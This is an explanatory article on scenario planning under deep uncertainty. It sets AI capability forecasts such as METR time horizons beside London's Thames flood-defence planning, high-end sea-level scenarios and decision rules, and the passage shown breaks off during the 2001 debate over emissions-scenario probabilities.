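# Scenario planning under deep uncertainty about AI capability trajectories

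## Deep uncertainty, forecasts and scenarios

Scenario planning is a family of methods for choosing what to do when the future is uncertain. Planners describe several possible futures, work out how each plan would fare in each one, and look for a plan that does reasonably well in all of them. Forecasters instead estimate how likely each future is. Military strategists and oil companies developed scenario planning in the decades after the Second World War. Engineers later applied it to flood defences and water supply, and governments and research groups began applying it to artificial intelligence in the 2020s.

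A government needs years to build a laboratory for testing AI models, train inspectors or pass a law, and by then AI capability could be near today's level or far above it. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the horizon of the best public models in November 2026 at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

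Over a three-year plan, those figures leave a very wide range. If progress stopped, the horizon at the end would still be 27 hours. If progress returned to the pace that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found for the years since 2019, a doubling about every seven months, the horizon would reach roughly 950 hours, or half a working year. If the pace of late 2026 held, the horizon would double ten times, to about 27,600 hours, or some fourteen working years.

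Informed people disagree about where in this range, or beyond it, the truth will fall. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. It also quotes a sceptic who thinks the evidence behind such fears has too many gaps. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi concludes from this dispute that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

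### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Most later work starts from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. An insurer of ten thousand houses, for example, can predict its yearly losses quite well. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists because the situation is too unlike any other, such as a manufacturer's decision whether to launch a new product.

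Knight conceded that his distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference to how someone acts in a single case, a point that people who cite him often leave out. He thought that a person facing one uncertain decision still forms a feeling about the odds, expresses it as a number of successes in a number of trials, and acts on it as on any other probability.

Daniel Ellsberg challenged that idea in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) with an imaginary urn. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A player can bet on drawing a red ball or a black one, with a $100 prize for either, and many people choose red. The player then chooses between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow and one that pays $100 if it is black or yellow. Many of the same people now choose black or yellow.

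No single set of subjective probabilities can explain both choices. Let *p* be the player's probability for black. Choosing red over black implies that *p* is less than 1/3. In the second choice, black or yellow has a probability of exactly 2/3, while red or yellow has 1/3 + (2/3 − *p*), which is 1 − *p*. Choosing black or yellow therefore implies that *p* is greater than 1/3. The players avoid the bet with unknown odds both times, and Ellsberg called this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. Defenders of expected value reply that the players are making a mistake, and that a sensible person with no reason to favour black or yellow would set *p* at 1/3 and be indifferent. Ellsberg's players could answer that a probability of 1/3 based on counting balls deserves more trust than one based on knowing nothing.

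Everyone agrees that an ambiguous urn holds 90 balls of three colours, that *p* lies between 0 and 2/3, and that $100 is worth having. Under deep uncertainty, by contrast, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of a system, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value its outcomes. This is the usual definition, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave in 2003.

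AI meets all three conditions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models drafted and staff checked, found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They disagree about the model of the system, for instance whether present methods will keep improving as developers scale them up. They also disagree about dates. Prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s for AI that does most economically valuable work. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two descriptions sound nearly alike. Sarma and colleagues note that values differ too, so a government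 official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently.

### Percentiles and high-end scenarios

A forecaster who publishes a probability distribution for a quantity states how likely it is to fall in any given range. If the forecaster gives a 95th percentile, they believe the quantity has a 95% chance of being at or below that value. In early 2026, a METR employee described a forecast of the best time horizon at the end of the year in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The forecast had a 20th percentile of about 15 hours, a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. This implies a 60% chance that the time horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours and a 20% chance that it would be longer.

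The author extended a trend to get these numbers, then raised the median somewhat in case progress had sped up. Soon afterwards a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, and the author decided the forecast had been too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours falls within the range the author had abandoned, though the comparison is loose because METR had by then moved to harder tasks. A percentile reflects what someone believes on a certain date, and it can change within weeks without any change in the world it describes.

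A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future that planners use to test their plans. It carries no probability unless its writer adds one. Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI governance, defines scenarios as combinations of parameters set to particular values, often with a narrative. Three possible arrival dates for advanced AI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe give nine scenarios, few enough to think through one at a time. But the group also cites a list of 14 parameters by Kilian and colleagues that yields 15,116,544 combinations. A planner who works with four scenarios therefore leaves out nearly all of these combinations and needs a reason for choosing those four.

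A high-end scenario describes an outcome near the top of what known mechanisms and limits allow by a given date. British planners used one for extreme sea levels in London. The writer of such a scenario claims that a chain of identified causes could produce the outcome in time, without estimating how often that would happen. The writer also claims that a much more extreme outcome would require an unknown mechanism or a mistake about a limit.

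People easily confuse this with a 95th percentile. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips, that each can perform at most 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit of computing work) per second, and that the company means to train one model on them for 100 days, which is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds. The most that the training run could use is

10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 8.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A forecaster knows that chips spend much of their time waiting for data and that the company may divert some of them to other work. She might therefore put the median at 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the 95th percentile at 4 × 10²⁶, less than half of the maximum. If she hears that customers are queuing for the same chips, she will lower her 95th percentile, but the maximum will not change. If the company buys more chips, the maximum will rise. The multiplication used to calculate the maximum gives no probability. A planner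 cannot tell from the 95th percentile alone how far the remaining 5% might reach, which may be almost all that a flood engineer or a safety regulator cares about.

Climate researchers have argued for two decades over whether, with enough effort, planners could assign probabilities to scenarios that depend on human choices that happen only once. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

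### Three decision rules

Planners who have a list of futures still need a rule for choosing a plan. Let *L*(*a*, *s*) be the loss from plan *a* in future *s*, and let *p*(*s*) be the probability of that future.

- **Least expected loss:** choose the plan with the smallest Σ *p*(*s*) × *L*(*a*, *s*), the average loss over all futures, weighted by probability.
- **Least worst loss:** choose the plan with the smallest value of max *L*(*a*, *s*), the loss in whichever future is worst for it. Economists call this maximin, because in terms of gains it maximises the minimum.
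- **Least worst regret:** first compute the regret *R*(*a*, *s*) = *L*(*a*, *s*) − min *L*(*b*, *s*), where the minimum runs over all available plans *b*. Regret is thus the loss from a plan in one future minus the loss from the best plan for that future. Then choose the plan with the smallest value of max *R*(*a*, *s*).

The three rules can lead to three different choices from the same figures. For example, a ministry could wait before building a laboratory to test AI models, build it in stages, or build all of it now. The losses below are invented and combine the cost of the building with the harm from untested models.

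| Plan | Loss if AI progress is slow | Loss if AI progress is fast | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Build in stages | 20 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Build all now | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

With a 20% chance of fast progress, the expected losses are 20 for waiting, 30 for building in stages and 52 for building everything now, so by that measure the ministry should wait. Building everything now has the smallest worst-case loss, and building in stages has the smallest worst-case regret.

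To minimise expected loss, a planner needs a probability for every future and losses measured on a scale where differences are meaningful. The probabilities can be rough. In this example, waiting is best when the chance of fast progress is below 40%, the staged option is best from 40% to 75%, and the full laboratory is best above 75%. Experts who put the chance at 10% and 30% would therefore make the same decision. Minimising expected loss suits people who make many decisions, since their good and bad luck can cancel out. Knight thought that nearly all decisions belong to such a series, except one that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake.

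Maximin requires a complete list of futures and a ranking of the worst outcomes, but no probabilities. It ignores everything else. If the full laboratory cost 59 in the slow future instead of 50, a planner following maximin would still build it to save 10 in a future that might be very unlikely.

Regret softens this, because it also counts the money wasted on precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. But it requires a complete list of plans as well as futures, and changing either list can reverse the choice. Consider a crash programme that loses 90 if progress is slow and 10 if it is fast. Although the ministry would never pick it, because its worst regret is 90, adding it to the list raises the worst regret of building in stages to 60, and the full laboratory now wins with 50. The full laboratory also wins if the original plans stay the same and a future of very fast progress is added,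 with losses of 300 for waiting, 250 for stages and 120 for the full laboratory. Including that future changes the choice even though nobody has said how probable it is. Planners who do without probabilities therefore have to argue over which futures belong on the list, and for those with the fastest progress that means arguing about mechanisms and limits.

### Compute, algorithms and the time horizon

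In the case of AI, that argument is chiefly about two drivers, the inputs that move capability. One is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. The other is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Forecasters often multiply them into a single quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year.

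If a developer uses ten times as much compute as in the base year, and better algorithms need only a third as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. This calculation is a simplification, because an algorithm that saves a lot of compute in a large training run may save little in a small one.

Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends among the more reliable signals of AI progress, but warn that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability. A planner who watched only compute would have missed a recent acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic found that its models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that faster growth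 in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how reliable these findings are because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones reports.

Drivers are inputs, and a planner also needs a measure of what comes out. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each AI model attempt the same tasks, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

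*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons at 80% success, which are much shorter. If β were 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of under seven.

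The estimates are less reliable for task lengths with few test tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours at least some of the time. With so few failures on long tasks to constrain the curve, the 12-hour estimate for that model had an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR added longer tasks for its November update.

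The 27-hour horizon refers to tasks with answers that can be checked, so it doesn't mean that a model can do half of all the jobs that take people 27 hours. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Results from ordinary work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.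 But the same OpenAI figures were 23% and 13% in March, so progress on real work was also fast.

The choice of measure affects a plan that is meant to change as AI advances. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners set triggers, observable thresholds at which they will revisit their assumptions. One of their examples is AI being able to complete software projects of several weeks on its own. At the pace of November 2026, the horizon on METR's tasks would pass two working weeks, or 80 hours, in less than six months, but on the work that OpenAI measured it had not yet reached a day.

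## Britain's extreme sea level scenario and London's flood plan

The planners of London's flood defences were among the first to combine a high-end scenario with triggers. The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, closes it when a North Sea storm pushes a high tide up the Thames. Such a surge can raise the water by one to three metres. The government built the Barrier in response to a 1953 surge that caused deaths and heavy damage in the eastern part of the estuary. Since the early 1980s, it has protected central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year.

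This protection weakens as the sea rises, and a replacement would cost billions of pounds and take decades to plan and build. In 2002 the Agency started the Thames Estuary 2100 project to plan the city's defences for the rest of the century. Its staff needed to know how far the sea could rise by 2100, but they could not get this from climate models. The models simulated fairly well how seawater expands as it warms, but they left out much of the behaviour of the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, which hold more than 99% of the world's ice.

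### The H++ scenario of 2009

The project's scientists wrote an extreme scenario called H++ ("high plus plus"). For the first version, they estimated the most that each known source could plausibly add to the water level and combined these maxima, without considering whether they could all occur together. This gave a rise of 4.2 m in extreme water levels by 2100. Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, describe this figure as deliberately pessimistic.

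In 2009, new modelling of storm surges and a closer look at how fast the sea rose in the distant past brought the figure down to 2.7 m. About 2 m of that was a rise in mean sea level and the rest came from storm surges, according to *A high-end estimate of sea-level rise for practitioners* by van de Wal, Nicholls and colleagues.

The UK Climate Projections of the same year included a version of the H++ scenario for the whole country. MCCIP (2021), a British partnership that reviews research on the marine climate, gives its range as 0.93 to 1.9 m of sea level rise by 2100, "for the purposes of contingency planning only". The scientists called the range improbable but did not assign it a probability. The British Geological Survey, which hosts a description of the data, notes that H++ rests partly on expert judgement and is meant to make users think about the thresholds of their defences and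 the limits to adaptation (BGS, 2017).

Most builders in England use allowances that officials derive from the 70th and 95th percentiles of the ordinary projections, and never need H++. The designers of a nuclear power station, whose site may have to stay dry for 150 years, also test their plans against H++.

### Building a high-end estimate from its parts

Van de Wal and colleagues, a group of 28 scientists and coastal planners, published a global high-end estimate of sea level rise in 2022 and showed each step of their work. They listed everything that raises the sea: melting glaciers, the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, the expansion of warming seawater, and water that moves from land to sea, mainly because people pump up groundwater. They then estimated how much each could add by a given date if warming reached 2 °C or 5 °C by 2100, and declined to say how likely either was. They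 included a mechanism only if scientists understood it well enough to quantify it and could explain why their figure was near the upper end of what might happen.

Glaciers were easy to estimate. Glacier models, driven by up to ten climate models, give a roughly normal distribution for the ice lost by 2100 at 5 °C of warming, with a mean equivalent to 0.159 m of sea level rise and a standard deviation of 0.086 m. The group took the mean plus two standard deviations and subtracted the ice that lies below sea level to get 0.27 m. If all glaciers melted, the sea would rise by only about 0.32 m, which the group used as its high-end figure for 2300.

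The models for Greenland leave out shifts in atmospheric circulation that could bring more warm air over the ice and double its surface melting. The group doubled the models' figure to 0.29 m to allow for this. The factor of two is a judgement, which the group presents as a stand-in for deep uncertainty about how the ice surface will respond.

Antarctica's contribution to sea level rise was the hardest to estimate. Floating ice shelves around its coast hold back the ice on land. If warm water from below or meltwater from above breaks up a shelf, the ice behind it flows faster. Where the ground slopes down towards the interior, the retreat can then sustain itself even if the climate stops warming. Tall ice cliffs may also collapse at the exposed edge, although glaciologists dispute how much this matters. Neither process can start while the shelves hold, and most studies find that the largest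 shelves will survive until about 2100 even at 5 °C of warming. The group therefore left runaway collapse out of its figure for 2100 and used the upper range of several ice sheet studies, 0.59 m. Its figure for 2300 is 6 m, because after that much warming the shelves would be long gone.

The table compares the group's high-end figures for 2100 at 5 °C with the medians from the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

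| Contributor | IPCC median (m) | High-end figure (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion of seawater | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Glaciers | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Greenland | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Antarctica | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Water from land | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.76 | 1.55 | 0.79 |

The remaining step is to decide which extremes can occur together. If one cause drives all five contributors, a world in which one is extreme is a world in which all are, and the high-end figures simply add up to 1.55 m. If the contributors are independent, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all five to reach their extremes at once. The differences from the median then combine like independent errors, as the square root of the sum of their squares:

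0.76 + √(0.06² + 0.09² + 0.16² + 0.47² + 0.01²) = 0.76 + 0.51 = 1.27 m.

Van de Wal and colleagues think the truth lies somewhere in between. Global warming affects both ice sheets, but the main influence is wind in Greenland and ocean currents under the ice shelves in Antarctica, and nobody knows how closely changes in the two ice sheets will be correlated. The researchers let planners choose a value within the range according to how much risk they can accept, or use the average, 1.41 m.

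The Antarctic figure matters more than this choice. Even with only Antarctica at its extreme and the other four contributors at their medians, the sea would rise by 1.23 m. Which extremes go together matters more for AI, because compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply. If each could plausibly reach ten times its median, and both did so together, effective compute would reach a hundred times its median.

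The same procedure gives 8.6 to 10.4 m for 2300, after warming of 8 to 10 °C. The group gave no figure for 2150, although many coastal structures built today will still be standing then. Sea level in 2150 would depend almost entirely on whether the big ice shelves broke up in 2090 or 2120, but the difference would hardly matter by 2300 because the ice would have had time to respond in either case. The group also warns that its figures may be too low, because most ice sheet models fail to reproduce the high sea levels of earlier warm periods and so may lack a mechanism that operated then.

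### Storylines and the new H++

Climate scientists call a scenario told as a sequence of physical causes, like the Antarctic one, a storyline. Researchers can check each cause separately, without a probability for the whole sequence. For example, an oceanographer can study whether warm water will reach a particular ice shelf, and a glaciologist can study how fast the ice behind it would move if the shelf broke.

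*High-Impact Low-Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK* (Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes six storylines for British planners about changes at or beyond the edge of the usual projections. In one, a tropical eruption on the scale of Tambora in 1815 cools Britain by up to 2.5 °C, and the effect fades over five years. In another, the Atlantic currents that warm Europe begin to collapse in 2030, and by 2050 Britain is 5 to 6 °C colder than it would otherwise have been. The other four are global warming well above 4 °C, a rapid fall in the air pollution that now masks some warming, winter weather disturbed by a fast-warming Arctic, and rapid ice loss that raises sea level.

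Arnell and colleagues assigned no likelihoods to the six storylines because what would drive them is deeply uncertain. A planner would learn little from averaging them anyway. The country gets hotter in some and colder in others, so the average is a fairly ordinary climate with neither extreme.

The Met Office, Britain's weather and climate service, and the Environment Agency have also produced a replacement for H++. H++ predated much of the research on unstable ice sheets, and its users wanted figures for particular places, for dates after 2100, and for the speed of the rise as well as its size. *A New Framework to Explore High-End Sea Level Rise for the UK* (Weeks, Allison and colleagues, 2025) provides all of these. In its main storyline, taken from the IPCC's assessment of unlikely but very damaging outcomes, the sea at all the UK's capital cities rises by more than 1 m by 2100 and more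 than 4 m by 2150. The rise passes 9 m by 2200 and 15 m by 2300, and at its fastest it exceeds 100 mm a year.

The figure for 2100 does not look alarming beside the old maximum of 1.9 m. Most of what is new concerns later dates. *Exploratory sea level projections for the UK to 2300 report*, an earlier set of official projections, gave a global rise of 1.7 to 4.5 m by 2300 under high emissions. The Met Office's *UK sea level projections to 2300* had warned that a much larger rise was possible and advised cautious planners to consult H++ scenarios too. The 4 m figure for 2150 deserves the most caution, because van de Wal and colleagues thought it extremely difficult to give a high-end figure for that period.

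Weeks and colleagues have planners first screen a decision against the one extreme storyline, without expecting everyone to build for 15 m. Suppose a council wants to resurface a coastal road that will last until 2050. Projections for 2050 differ little between low and high warming because the big ice shelves will still be in place, so the extreme storyline is unlikely to change the decision and the council can stop there. The same storyline would put a nuclear site that must stay dry until 2170 under several metres of water. That decision is sensitive to the storyline, so the site's owner goes on to compare the options, and the damage each would leave, across a wider library of plausible storylines. The owner might find that a wall built on foundations strong enough to let it be raised later does well in most of them.

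The procedure also includes an exercise in long-term thinking. The science writer Sidik describes a workshop in the magazine *Eos* where consultants, flood managers and climate advisers ran an imaginary British coastal city. The researchers revealed sea level rise in stages, and at each stage the players faced the consequences of their earlier decisions. Sidik also reports that, in November 2025, official guidance still included a worst case of 1.9 m by 2100 for planners to consider.

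A 2026 study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol shows how much projected sea level rise depends on which storyline a planner picks. According to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026), the sea around Britain would rise by 0.4 to 0.6 m by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 m by 2300 if countries kept their current emissions pledges. By 2300, about 1.7 million more people would live in places at risk of coastal flooding. In what the researchers call a reasonable worst case, the rise by 2300 exceeds 15 m, and a severe flood would leave large parts of west and north London under a metre of water.

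### A percentile with the same value

Other researchers start from probabilities. In *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* (2024), Benjamin Grandey and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore combined ice sheet models and expert elicitations from the IPCC's assessment. In the elicitations, ice sheet specialists stated how much melting they thought possible and how likely. The combined distribution gives more weight to the models in the middle and to the experts in the tails. Under high emissions, it gives a 90% chance of a rise between 0.5 and 1.9 m by 2100, with 1.9 m as the 95th percentile.

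The top of the old H++ range was also 1.9 m, but it was meant as the limit of plausible sea level rise. Grandey and colleagues estimate 1.9 m as the 95th percentile. An engineer who builds a wall for 1.9 m because of H++ believes that no known mechanism will raise the sea above it this century, whereas one who relies on the percentile accepts a 5% chance that the wall will be too low.

That 5% also holds only if emissions are high. A planner who gave the high-emissions pathway a 10% chance, and thought a rise above 1.9 m impossible on any other pathway, would put the overall chance at 0.5%. A planner who was certain of high emissions would put it at 5%. To calculate an overall chance from the percentile, a planner would need to judge how likely high emissions are, which Grandey and colleagues did not do.

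Scenarios and percentiles are harder to separate in practice than advocates of either suggest. Arnell and colleagues assign no likelihoods, but they took the 2.0 to 2.2 m rise by 2100 in their sea level storyline from the 95th percentile of a high-end IPCC projection. They note that another team arrived at slightly lower values because it chose a different percentile. The storyline's causal chain explains how the sea could rise so far, but the figure an engineer uses in a design depends on a statistical convention.

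### The case against worst cases

Critics of worst-case planning say the choice of a worst case is subjective, and sea level projections partly support them. Van de Wal and colleagues used largely the same evidence as the IPCC, yet their high-end figure for Greenland in 2100 is 0.29 m, while the IPCC's highest comparable figure is 0.59 m. For total sea level rise by 2300, the figures are 10.4 m and 16.2 m. A city that can defend itself against 10 m might have to give up at 16 m, and the difference between the two totals comes mostly from how the two groups interpreted a few papers on Antarctica.

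Planning for a worst case can also waste money. If London had started building for the 4.2 m of the first H++, its engineers would have learned within a few years that scientists now thought 2.7 m was enough. The British government tries to prevent this by using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out possibilities so improbable that planning for them would take a disproportionate share of resources. American army engineers made a similar distinction after the Mississippi flood of 1927. They designed for a "maximum probable flood" and rejected a larger "maximum possible flood" because it required a sequence of storms they found too implausible. Both rules depend on a judgement of probability, though neither required anyone to write down a number.

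High-end storylines can also mislead people. Joanne Williams of the National Oceanography Centre, quoted by the Science Media Centre, says they need careful presentation because good decisions can still avoid the outcomes they describe. A single new paper that raises the worst case can also disorient planners, an effect van de Wal and colleagues call whiplash. In 2016 two researchers published a model in which ice cliffs collapse quickly once the ice shelves have gone, and many estimates of the worst case went up. By 2021 the same researchers, working with colleagues and better estimates of surface melting, had found that the large shelves would probably survive the century. A planner who had redesigned a flood wall in 2016 might have had to redesign it again five years later.

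Defenders of scenarios reply that the tail of a probability distribution also depends on judgement. Nobody has watched an ice sheet collapse, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often it happens. The 95th percentile is shaped by numbers that experts gave, and the published results do not show which mechanisms each expert had in mind. Van de Wal and colleagues suspect that the 2016 paper influenced one such exercise, but they cannot confirm it because the discussions were closed. They also argue that exact percentiles suggest more knowledge than anyone has. But when two groups disagree about a storyline, a reader can trace the disagreement to one row of a table and ask for the reasons. If glaciologists revise the Antarctic figure, the other four figures can stay as they are.

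This reply convincingly shows that a percentile in the far tail is no more objective than a well-documented scenario, and is often harder to check. But a treasury still needs at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend on protection against H++ rather than on hospitals. The London planners avoided this problem for a time by spending very little on H++ itself.

### Pathways for the Thames

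The Thames Estuary 2100 team started from London's flood defences, whereas climate planners usually start from projections, work out the damage and then look for remedies. According to Reeder and Ranger, the team first looked for thresholds, the water levels at which something would have to change. These included the level at which the river walls would no longer suffice, the level at which the Barrier would no longer stop a 1-in-1,000 storm tide, and the highest level that a modified Barrier could handle. With a rise of 5 m, it would be difficult to protect London in its present form at all, and people might have to retreat from some districts.

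The team then listed what could be done at each threshold and joined the measures into sequences called adaptive pathways, in which the rise of the sea determines when to take the next step. One pathway begins with higher walls in the outer estuary after about 20 to 30 cm of rise. At 60 to 70 cm, operators would rotate the Barrier's gates beyond their normal closed position to gain height, and at 80 to 90 cm engineers would rebuild parts of it. The complete pathway copes with about 2.3 m. Other pathways lead to a new barrier downstream. Only a barrage, a permanent dam across the estuary with locks for ships, would cope with the original 4.2 m.

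The team made limited use of H++, which determined how far the map of pathways had to extend and kept the barrage among the options. To compare the options' costs and benefits, the team used a central projection of 0.9 m by 2100. Under that projection, a new barrier at Long Reach, downstream of the present one, ranked slightly above improving the old Barrier. Using H++ instead changed the ranking of the long-term options but not the actions for the next few decades, because the pathways share their first steps and divide only after more than 50 cm of rise. Reeder and Ranger report that, for the same reason, the cut from 4.2 m to 2.7 m did not change the plan's advice on near-term decisions.

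The argument over how bad the worst case could be was thus useful for the map, but London did not need to settle it before acting. The team chose measures that made sense in every future, such as repairing and raising existing walls, and put off the expensive choice until it knew more. A planner who only minimised the worst loss might have begun work on a barrage at once.

### Lead times and decision points

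Waiting works only if the planners stop waiting in time. For each measure the team estimated the level at which London would need it and the number of years it would take to plan, approve and build. The decision has to come that many years earlier:

decision level = level at which the defence fails − (rate of rise × lead time).

Suppose a flood defence will fail after another 50 cm of sea level rise and takes 30 years to replace. If the sea rises by 3.6 mm a year, it will rise about 11 cm during those 30 years, so planners can wait until it has risen 39 cm before they decide to replace the defence. At 10 mm a year it will rise 30 cm, so they have to decide at 20 cm. At 100 mm a year, the fastest rate in the storyline by Weeks and colleagues, it will rise 3 m. Measurements of local sea level could not then give enough warning, and planners would have to act on evidence from the ice.

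The plan came into force in 2012 with a schedule of deadlines. The Agency updates the whole plan every ten years, and the first full review ended in 2023. The review kept the required heights of the defences and changed only the dates.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose the Barrier's successor or upgrade | 2050 | 2040 |
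| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The decision about the Barrier was moved ten years earlier, although the date for having the new defence in operation stayed at 2070. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the change leaves enough time for planning and approval before construction. The lead time grew from 20 years to 30, while the forecast of when the Barrier would fall short did not change. A slow approval process can therefore reduce the time left to decide, though people who write plans with triggers tend to worry about the science behind the threshold.

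Keeping options open also ties up land. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the end of the century, four of which have very similar balances of costs and benefits. Until it chooses one, the Agency needs rights to the land for all of them, in an estuary where land is in great demand. It has marked out areas of interest of 4 km² at Long Reach and 7 km² near Gravesend. Whichever option it picks by 2040, the Agency expects London to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120. The gates would close so often by 2120 that ships would need the locks to get through.

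### Watching for the triggers

The Environment Agency checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, peak water levels, river flows, the condition of the walls, the use of the Barrier and the number of people living on the flood plain. In the first decade, sea level rise was the clearest signal. The Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) puts the average rise at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, at 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018 but 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. For its review, the Agency adopted the highest of the official projections published in 2018, in which the sea at Southend rises by 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100.

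The tide gauges do not show which scenario London is in. The rate of sea level rise they recorded fitted both the projection in the original plan and the highest of the newer ones, and the Agency warned that changes in emissions or in the Antarctic ice could cause sea level to depart from either projection. None of the ten headline indicators concerns Antarctica. The Agency follows the ice indirectly, through updates to national projections, which can be a decade apart. That may be good enough while the big ice shelves hold, but the Agency would be slow to learn that they had begun to break up.

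Another trigger is the number of times the Barrier closes. Engineers need time between closures for maintenance, and ships need to pass, so the Agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Higher walls upstream must be ready by the time the average approaches that limit, so that the Barrier can stay open on more of the high tides. The count varies widely from year to year. The gates closed 50 times in the twelve months to mid-2014, but only two other years up to 2020 had more than ten closures, and the Agency found no statistically significant upward trend. A planner who acted on 2013–14 alone would have raised the walls decades early, but waiting for a significant trend may mean starting late.

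In August 2026 the Agency added a summary of its latest five-yearly monitoring review to its website. The same month the Financial Times reported, according to 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, that the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, up to twenty years sooner than planned. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that frequent use had worn the structure out faster than expected and hindered repairs. They expected 50 closures a year by 2035. If a replacement still takes 30 years from decision to operation, having one working by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and having one working by 2050 would have required a decision by 2020, when the count of closures still showed no significant rise.

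## The highest emissions scenario and the dispute over its probability

Sea-level rise depends partly on how much carbon dioxide people emit, and the researchers who write emissions scenarios have usually declined to say how likely each one is. In 2000 an IPCC team published 40 scenarios for the twenty-first century. It wrote storylines about population, economic growth and technology, and used six computer models to turn them into emissions. The team recommended using scenarios for systems that are inherently unpredictable or poorly understood. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) recount in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* that the team argued nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the 40, and that the full range described the uncertainty best.

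### The exchange of 2001

The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature*, arguing that experts should say how likely the scenarios were. He reasoned that governments must know how likely warming is before they can decide how to fight it, and that if experts do not supply probabilities, the people who use the scenarios will make up their own. According to the IPCC's (2007) later summary of his side of the argument, experts would also estimate the probabilities better because they have established techniques for controlling well-known biases in judgement.

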